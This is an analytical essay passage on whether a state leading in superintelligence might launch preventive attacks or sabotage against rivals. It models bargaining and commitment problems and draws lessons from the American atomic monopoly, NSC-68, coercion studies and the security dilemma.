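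The case for attacking also depends on victory lasting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that theories of the commitment problem don't explain how fighting solves it, short of destroying one of the two sides. This matters for AI because a country can rebuild its data centres. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed but only extends a two-year lead to four years. With v = 0.5, that raises the leader's total from 0.55 to 0.595, so the attack is worthwhile only if the leader's losses from fighting are below 0.045. A permanent victory would justify losses nearly ten times as large. A leader persuaded by the argument for war would therefore gain little by destroying only the rival's computers. It would want to replace the rival's government, occupy the country or impose lasting inspections.

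### How long would the lead last?

So far, leads in AI have been short. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

Followers catch up partly by copying. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A company can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. The most valuable thing a spy could steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Delaney argues that if a follower could keep stealing weights well into an intelligence explosion, a large gap between it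 and the leader might never open. Espionage also helped end the American atomic monopoly after four years.

A lead in superintelligence could last longer than these cases suggest. Developers might keep their best models to themselves, so outsiders couldn't train on those models' answers. Anyone who stole a model would still need computers to run it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models as the United States. With a tenth of the chips, it could run about a tenth as many automated researchers.

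Months are also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is. If AI research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Once progress slowed again, a rival could close that gap within months. A large but short-lived lead is the most dangerous case in the model, because the leader is likely to win now but can't expect to stay ahead for long.

The leader would have to exploit the gap quickly, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists keeping the lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American national project to control advanced AI. If turning better software into a usable arsenal takes three years and the lead lasts two, the leader never gets its 95% chance of winning. A short lead therefore makes an attack more attractive but less feasible. These effects needn't cancel out,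 especially if the attack relies on hacking, which doesn't have to wait for weapons to be manufactured.

### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a study published by the American research organisation RAND, develops a framework for judging when AGI might tempt a state into a preventive attack and applies it to three scenarios. Its four variables, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, are the shift in power that a state expects, how well the various ways of preventing that shift would work, what they would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to the gap between p and v, to p itself and to c. The simple model leaves out the fourth, which matters because a government that expects war anyway gives up less by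 fighting now.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. That fits the model, in which a state attacks only when it has a high chance of success, can bear the consequences and is about to lose its lead. They also find that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one.

A state that already has AGI is probably more likely to attack than one trying to stop a rival from getting there first. The state with AGI can use it in the attack and knows from experience what the technology can do. The other state must fight with ordinary forces over a project that may never succeed, and it could instead wait and copy its rival.

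But a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to stop only one advanced project, while a state trying to preserve its own has to stop every project that might catch up, and keep doing so as the necessary knowledge spreads. The leader also has more to lose if peace breaks down, and more ways to get what it wants without a war.

The beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous only partly fit their ranking. As Import AI quotes them, the odds of attack are highest if a state's leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If being first brings a lasting advantage whatever the rival does, v is close to 1 and the leader doesn't need to attack. It has reason to attack only if it thinks its advantage would last with the rival shut out and would vanish otherwise. The state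 that is behind has reason to fear a lasting first-mover advantage in either case. These beliefs therefore seem at least as likely to produce attacks on the leader as attacks by it, so the ranking deserves only moderate confidence. The estimate that war is unlikely seems more reliable.

A government could also weaken the motive to attack by preparing to lose its lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however the race goes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the model, such preparation raises v. A government, whether Chinese or American, has less reason to fight to stop a rival from getting AGI if it thinks it could live with the rival having it.

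### Growing instead of fighting

A leader could use its time ahead to get richer instead of attacking. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* lists outgrowing the rest of the world as one route to a decisive advantage. Suppose two economies start out equal, AI raises the leader's growth to 30% a year, and the rival's stays at 5%. The leader would have about 61% of their combined output after two years and 89% after ten. If bargaining power followed output, growth would raise v from 0.5 to 0.8 in about six and a half years, or in just over two years if the leader's economy doubled every year.

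At 30% growth, then, a two-year lead would help the leader but be too short to make it safe. Bargaining power also depends on more than output, as North Korea shows. The rival would see the gap widening and might attack before its position became hopeless. Still, growth funds further growth, and war would interrupt it. Delaney argues that a confrontation between the United States and China could draw resources away from explosive growth at home.

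### Buying consent

States have often paid for things they might have fought over. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, although the war came anyway. Fearon also describes "compensation", in which a European state that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it.

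A state with superintelligence could offer its rival a share of the new wealth in return for limits on the rival's AI. After ten years of growth in the example above, the leader could double its rival's income by giving up about 12% of its own. That seems a small loss compared with a war. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a version of this trade.

The obstacle is again trust, but now the rival can't trust the leader. If the rival accepts a deal, it gives up its chance of catching up, and with it any means of making the leader keep honoring the deal. Fearon describes the same problem in bargaining over strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands near Leningrad to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

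The Finnish case is also a reason to doubt the assumption that a rival would concede everything while it was behind. It might give up trade, money or disputed land but still refuse to close its AI programme, the concession the leader needs most. If the rival still had nuclear forces able to retaliate, it could refuse with some confidence.

The leading state could try to bind itself. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's rules that the system must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a replacement without this safeguard, though he thinks it may be reluctant to accept such strict limits. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* proposes AI lie detectors for leaders who sign treaties. Both ideas would work equally well for China if it were ahead. But to trust the AI's rules, the rival would have to check that the AI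 it had inspected was the one in use and that no other system existed. A lie detector could show what a leader intends on the day of signing, but that is poor evidence of what that leader or a successor will want after ten years of dominance.

Agreement would be easier if the leader also wanted the limits for its own protection. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games. Adding shared dangers to these games, such as misuse or AI that pursues unintended goals, could create conditions for the two sides to cooperate against the technology's spread. The leader's fear of an accident might then last longer than its generosity, so the rival could rely partly on that fear.

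### Sabotage as a substitute for war

If the rival won't sell, the leader can turn to sabotage. Delaney discusses sabotage mainly as an option for the trailing state, but a state with superintelligence would be better at it. Each successful act of sabotage would keep the rival behind and prolong the period in which it had to give way to the leader.

The model allows a rough comparison between sabotage and war. An attack is worth 0.95 − c to the leader, where c is the leader's losses from war. If sabotage reliably kept the rival behind for good, the leader would hold the whole prize, minus the resources the campaign used each year. If c is 0.10, sabotage is better as long as it uses less than 15% of the prize's yearly yield. Powell describes the opposite case, in which a state goes to war because holding off a threat forever would take more resources than trying to remove it. A state with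 superhuman hackers might need few resources to sustain a permanent campaign.

An attack might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of the MAIM proposal, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The first objection applies more to missiles than to hacking, and may not hold for a state with superintelligence. The second is harder to answer, because a state that misses one hidden project may lose its monopoly.

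Barnett and Scher warn that mutual threats of sabotage keep the peace only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. Both sides probably can today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If a later method needed far fewer chips, the leader would have to search a rival's whole country instead of watching its largest data centres. Quiet sabotage would no longer be enough, and the leader would have to choose between accepting a competitor and demanding inspections backed by force.

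Sabotage would be the easiest form of attack to begin because, as Delaney notes, states already treat cyberattacks as normal. But a leading state that chose sabotage over war might have to keep it up for years, against a nuclear-armed rival that might eventually retaliate.

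## Why did the United States not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb?

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. The previous section argued that a state is most tempted to attack when it is ahead but won't stay ahead. Yet the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor gave it an ultimatum. The reasons matter more here than the outcome, because only some of them would also restrain a state with superintelligence.

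### Japan, August 1945

The United States used the bomb almost as soon as it had one. It tested the first device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the dead by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. A committee under the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had advised using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Some scientists on the project disagreed, and the Franck Report, written by a group in Chicago in June 1945, proposed demonstrating the weapon in an empty place first. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings.

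The decision to bomb Hiroshima was easier than a decision to attack the Soviet Union would have been. The United States and Japan had been at war for more than three years, and Japan had no atomic bombs with which to retaliate. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945, killing perhaps 100,000 people. President Truman had to decide whether to hold back one more weapon in a war he wanted to end. Hiroshima is therefore good evidence that a democracy is capable of using a terrible new weapon on cities, but poor evidence about whether it would attack a country with which it is at peace.

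Truman's attitude also changed within days. On 10 August he forbade any further atomic bombing without his express order. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, he told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to give up the monopoly. An international authority would own or manage everything dangerous in atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the weapon and destroy existing bombs, with controls afterward. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes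 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

This was a commitment problem for both sides. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise. Historians disagree about how sincere either offer was. The American navy tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, and Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme the previous August. Baruch's plan probably had little chance, however he worded it. Still, it shows that a state with a monopoly on a decisive weapon may offer to give it up, and that the offer can fail because the weaker state has to take the first risk.

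### An arsenal mostly on paper

The American monopoly was much weaker in practice than it sounds. The American figures below are official counts released decades later, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
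| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

Until 1948 only about 30 bombers, all modified B-29s based in New Mexico, could carry an atomic bomb. Each bomb took a team of 39 men more than two days to assemble, and the aircraft needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to the western half of Berlin, which the United States, Britain and France occupied. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, and many observers took this as an atomic threat, but none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. He supplied the city by air instead of using force, and Stalin lifted the blockade after almost eleven months. When officials pressed Truman in July 1948 to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, he refused, saying that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it killed women and children. But in September he told his defence secretary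 that he would use the bomb if he had to.

The crisis made the government take atomic strategy more seriously. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* describes how the Air Force sent General Curtis LeMay in October 1948 to rebuild Strategic Air Command, which flew the atomic bombers. In January 1949 LeMay ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his account not one crew finished the mission as planned. That May a military committee judged that atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and still not defeat the Soviet Union, and that they would not seriously hinder its army from advancing into Western Europe.

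The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on Soviet targets, while Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. An American attack therefore had the best chance of working in the years after the monopoly ended, and a history that stops in 1949 would leave those years out.

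### Calls for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were "truly realistic" it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press the Soviet Union into a world government, by threat of war if necessary. He thought the Soviet Union would probably give in. He expected it to overrun Western Europe if it fought instead, but wrote in 1948, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." Russell later led the British campaign for nuclear disarmament, but when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it.

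The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was blunter. In a 1957 obituary, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark is second-hand, but it fits what colleagues remembered of his views. Those views did not keep him from becoming one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955.

Officials who talked publicly about starting a war fared worse. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience in Boston that Americans should be ready to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel co-operation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech at once, and the next year Truman made Matthews ambassador to Ireland. A few days after the speech, Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could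 "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and he retired within months.

LeMay was more careful. In March 1954 an officer at a briefing asked how his plans fitted the policy that the United States would never strike first. LeMay replied that he wasn't advocating preventive war, but that if the United States were "pushed in the corner far enough, we would not hesitate to strike first". He kept his command and later led the Air Force.

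Gentile, a historian of American air power, finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread after 1945. Leaders often spoke of it cryptically, because striking first went against a strong American ideal. The cases of Matthews and Anderson also help explain the caution. The government punished officials who publicly advocated an attack, but it didn't search out and remove those who privately favoured one.

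### Truman and Eisenhower decide against it

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of national strategy. It produced *NSC-68* (1950), a secret National Security Council paper that shaped American policy for years. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the drafting between February and April 1950. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. *NSC-68* predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to make a surprise atomic attack heavy enough to put American survival in doubt. Nitze and his fellow drafters thus believed that the United States was about to lose its lead and that the consequences could be fatal.

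They still rejected war. They considered four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing into isolation, fighting, or quickly building up Western strength. The National Security Council paper's first argument against fighting was military. Atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most of Eurasia. The paper also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, people in allied countries even more so, and that a decent international order would be hard to build on such a victory. It ruled out preventive war but allowed a pre-emptive strike if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to start.

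Truman made the rejection public on 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech, when he called preventive war "the weapon of dictators". Officials raised the question again under his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, because the Soviet Union was acquiring much larger bombs. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of an endless arms race grew unbearable, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". The following spring, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed considering deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, objected that this went against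 every principle on which the nation was founded.

Eisenhower decided against preventive war in 1954. In June he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving, ruined and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed such a war, and his basic policy paper at the end of the year called for the United States and its allies to reject the idea.

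### Why they held back

Historians have offered at least five explanations for American restraint, and most of them fit some years better than others.

A shortage of bombs explains much of American restraint before 1949, but very little of it by 1954. In 1949, the military committee found that the bombers couldn't even stop the Soviet army. In March 1954, a naval officer at LeMay's briefing noted that the planned attack would leave the Soviet Union "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours".

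Complacency may also have contributed to American restraint in the early years. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date at the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb the next month. In the previous section's model, a leader who has a 95% chance of victory, and whose rival will eventually catch up completely, should attack if the losses from war would be less than a certain share of what is at stake. That share is about 36% if the leader expects a four-year lead, but only about 13% if the leader expects a 20-year lead. The real American chance of victory in 1946 was far below 95%, but the comparison shows how much overestimating a lead can contribute to peace. After August 1949, however, American leaders knew that time was short, and they still didn't attack.

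Western Europe was exposed to a Soviet invasion throughout the American monopoly. In *NSC-68* the Joint Chiefs judged that in 1950 the Soviet Union could overrun nearly all of it apart from Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. Historians have since found that Western estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, since many of the divisions existed mainly on paper, but American leaders acted on the estimates they had. The threat to invade Europe gave the Soviet Union some of the deterrence that a second-strike capability provides today. America's European allies therefore had good reason to object to an atomic attack, and they also controlled bases that the bombers needed. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that he was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to argue against it.

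It is harder to judge how much moral objections mattered. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces how a belief that using nuclear weapons was unthinkable developed after 1945 and came to limit what officials would discuss. Some of the best evidence comes from people who resented this belief. In March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which they would hardly have said if it had no effect. But a state could be reluctant to use nuclear weapons and still be willing to attack by other means. The moral objection to starting a war is separate, and *NSC-68* and Ridgway both appealed to it.

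The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) gives reasons not to put too much weight on principle as an explanation for American restraint. It finds that preventive war had serious support well inside the government between 1949 and 1954, and that American policy changed with the military balance. Officials avoided risks in Korea in the winter of 1950, when they felt weak, and became more willing to escalate as the arsenal grew. This looks more like a government waiting until it was ready than one that had ruled out war. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats it as a puzzle that the United States did not even make a serious threat before 1949, since stopping the Soviet bomb programme would have required less than conquering the country. Part of the answer may be that American intelligence did not know where all the Soviet plants were.

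The evidence is consistent with the main reason changing over time. Until about 1949, the United States couldn't have won quickly and didn't think it needed to hurry. In the early 1950s it feared losing Europe, and by 1954 Eisenhower saw no use for the kind of victory he could have won. Moral objections and prudence both favored restraint throughout. Truman and Eisenhower never had to turn down an attack that looked easy, safe and useful, so nobody can tell from their conduct whether conscience alone would have stopped them.

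### Did the monopoly win concessions?

A state might profit from being able to attack even if it never does. The early evidence from the American monopoly gives little support for this. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. He joked to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he had one in his hip pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. During the monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin. Stalin had decided that showing fear would invite more demands, and his spies had reported how slowly the United States was making bombs. The Soviet Union conceded very little while it was behind, contrary to the assumption in the previous section's model that a rival in that position concedes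 everything.

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) looked for a wider pattern in 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change from another and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases.

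These raw figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear states may make demands that targets are more likely to resist. But Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states made demands about territory or leadership, which targets resist most, less often than other states did (51% against 72%). After they adjusted for the stakes, conventional strength and past conflicts, the predicted success rate was 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for others, a difference that could be due to chance. Nuclear states were also about as likely as others to make a show of force.

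They argue that a nuclear bomb is a poor tool for seizing things, since it can destroy a disputed city but can't occupy it. A state that used one over a modest quarrel would also suffer a backlash far larger than the gain. Targets know this, so they defy nuclear threats. In 1979, for example, Iran kept its American hostages although it had no nuclear weapons and little to lose by releasing them.

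Matthew Kroenig reaches a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, and expects the side with more weapons to take larger risks because it would suffer less in a war. He examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, giving 52 pairings. The side with more warheads achieved its aims a little over half the time, and the side with fewer about one time in six. The link between superiority and victory weakens or disappears under reasonable changes to how the crises are coded and modelled, although Kroenig called the finding "strong and unambiguous" on the political science blog Duck of Minerva.

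The two studies also measure different things. Kroenig counts a state as winning a crisis even if it made no threat, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of the crises in the database he uses contain no coercive threat. One of them is the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo, which the database records as an American victory and a Soviet defeat although neither country had threatened the other. Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data do consist of threats, but Downes and Glaser point out in *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024) that only six of the roughly 50 made by nuclear states involved a nuclear threat. Most of the rest show how well conventional threats work for countries that have nuclear weapons.

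Neither study provides much evidence about 1945 to 1949. Kroenig leaves out cases in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann include them, but their list of failed threats by nuclear states has no American demand on the Soviet Union in any year. The United States hardly tried to exploit its monopoly, so we can't tell from this period what it would have gained by doing so.

Downes and Glaser count only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They find ten since 1945, three of which succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With only ten cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. They leave out Berlin in 1948 because the United States was trying to deter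 the Soviet Union there. They also reject Eisenhower's later claim that a nuclear threat ended the Korean War, since none of the messages he was supposed to have sent stands up to scrutiny.

They attribute the mixed record to which governments stay in a crisis. A government that expects a nuclear threat and goes ahead anyway has already decided that it cares enough to face one, so it learns nothing new from the other side's larger arsenal. A surprise threat is different because the target must revise its whole estimate of the war. Japan is their clearest example, though an imperfect one, because it had already lost its navy and most of its cities, and the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks the Soviet declaration did more than the atomic bombs to bring about the surrender.

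### From the bomb to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the American nuclear monopoly to ask whether a state with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", his term for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. He describes two ways the United States might have tried to form one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened or bombed any country that started a nuclear programme, as Russell and von Neumann wanted. Or it could have given up its bombs in exchange for a strong international authority, as Baruch proposed. Bostrom thinks conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkably great moral, economic and human harm, even during the monopoly.

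He then imagines a state so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, hurting nobody and damaging almost nothing. He argues that a first strike would be much more tempting, and the history supports him. Truman and Eisenhower held back mostly because attacking with atomic bombs would have killed millions of civilians, lost Europe, horrified allies and left a ruined country to govern. Superintelligence might reduce all of these harms. The objection to starting a war would remain, but it has never been the only thing restraining Americans.

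Unlike Truman during the American monopoly, a present-day leader would also have to consider nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949, and for some years afterwards it could barely reach American cities. The United States, Russia and China can all retaliate today, so attacking any of them would risk far more than attacking the Soviet Union would have in 1948, unless superintelligence first made a disarming strike possible.

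The delay between inventing the bomb and having a usable arsenal also protected the Soviet Union. The United States took more than three years to go from its first test to 50 bombs and a few dozen suitable aircraft, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb before American planners thought they could win. A state with superintelligence would face a similar, though perhaps shorter, delay unless it attacked by hacking alone. It may also be less complacent than Groves, who believed in a 20-year lead, because rival AI companies now release comparable models within weeks of each other.

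The lesson about coercion applies less well to superintelligence. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats fail because the bomb is too destructive for ordinary disputes. A state with superintelligence might be able to shut down a rival's ports for a day and then restore them, and it could carry out such a threat without causing a war or worldwide outrage. If its rivals did not know it could do this, it would also have the element of surprise that Downes and Glaser find in the Japanese case. A nuclear-armed target could still refuse demands, as North Korea does.

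The case also shows only how one democracy behaved, under two presidents who had both seen a world war up close. Stalin never had a monopoly, so the record doesn't show what the Soviet Union would have done with one.

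## How does fear of a rival lead states to build decisive weapons or to strike first?

Fear of a rival can lead a state to build a decisive weapon or to strike first. The United States started building an atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and some of its officials later wanted to attack the Soviet Union because they feared a Soviet one. Such fear may be mistaken, and acting on it can make a cautious rival dangerous.

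### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Before 1914, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its food imports, but the same navy could starve Germany. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different from offence, a state can protect itself with fortifications that threaten nobody. If attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even a peaceful state has to arm quickly, and its neighbours can't tell that it is peaceful.

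Offensive AI is hard to tell apart from defensive AI. A system that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Governments will also struggle to judge who is ahead. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way analysts count aircraft or missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its forces.

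Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that arming against a rival that is only afraid makes it more afraid and leaves both sides worse off, while holding back against a rival set on expansion invites an attack. The right policy therefore depends on what the rival wants, which is usually what a government knows least about.

### Closing windows

A state may also fear its own decline. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) argues that states are more likely to attack during a "window", a period in which they are stronger than they expect to be later. A rival's promises can't remove this temptation because of the commitment problem. Japan in 1941 is a standard example. The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of the American navy's strength to 30% by 1944. Many of Japan's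 leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they attacked Pearl Harbor because they thought waiting would be worse.

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the largest wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. In the spring of 1914, Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and urged a preventive war while Germany could still win. By Copeland's argument, the state most likely to start a major war would be one that had superintelligence and expected to lose its lead.

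Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) objects that states often let such windows pass. Germany had a better opportunity to attack in 1905 than in 1914, because Japan had just defeated the Russian army and Russia was in revolt, but it stayed at peace. The United States also let a window pass in the early 1950s. Researchers who start from wars will find closing windows behind many of them but miss the windows that nobody used. Great powers are often declining relative to some rival, and they seldom attack for that reason alone.

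Psychology may help explain which leaders take the risk. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In one of their experiments, people chose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble costs more on average, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. Rose McDermott applied the theory to presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). One of her cases is Jimmy Carter, who already faced serious losses at home and abroad when he ordered the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980.

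The effect could be large for a state about to lose its lead in AI. In the bargaining model described earlier, peace was worth 0.55 of the disputed prize to a leader with a two-year lead and a rival that would fully catch up. If the only drawback of war were the chance of losing the whole prize, a leader that weighed outcomes evenly would want at least a 55% chance of winning before it fought. But if the leader thought of the whole prize as already its own, peace would feel like a sure loss of 0.45. Under the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to laboratory choices in 1992, it would then accept war with only about a 44% chance of winning.

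Those choices involved modest sums of money, and a president has advisers and far more to lose. Researchers also struggle to identify a president's reference point without inferring it from what the president did. The theory is most worrying when both sides think they are losing. This might happen in an AI race if the leading state took its lead for granted and saw any narrowing of it as a loss, while the trailing state feared for its independence.

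### How fear built the bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Refugees from Hitler did much of the early work on the bomb in Britain and the United States, and many of them believed German scientists were ahead.

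By mid-1942 the German government had decided against an all-out bomb programme. The Americans didn't learn this until November 1944, when investigators in Strasbourg found German scientists' papers that showed how little progress the Germans had made. The Manhattan Project still continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left that winter because the German threat had gone, and historians know of no other scientist who resigned for that reason.

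By then the project had other purposes. Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Groves say that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. The money already spent was another reason to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, then a senior White House official, warned Roosevelt that spending had reached nearly $2 billion and that failure would bring a relentless investigation. Although fear of Germany had started the project, good news about Germany was no longer enough to stop it. The same could happen with AI, because companies have commercial reasons to keep developing it regardless of what governments learn about foreign rivals.

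The "missile gap" shows how mistaken fear of a rival can produce an arms race. In early 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 long-range missiles by the middle of 1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led analysts to lower their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, and the true figure was about four. The United States was well ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to narrow the American lead by secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba.

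Statistics support a loose link between danger and the decision to seek nuclear weapons. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way studied which of 154 countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2000. Countries with long-running rivalries or frequent military disputes were more likely to seek the bomb, while countries with a powerful ally were less likely to. Only nine countries built a bomb in that period, so a few unusual cases can change the result. Mark Bell retested the usual explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2015) and found that most were not robust and did little to improve predictions. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had dangerous neighbours and started work towards a bomb, but stopped under American pressure.

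### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Statistical tests showed that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the other before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic.

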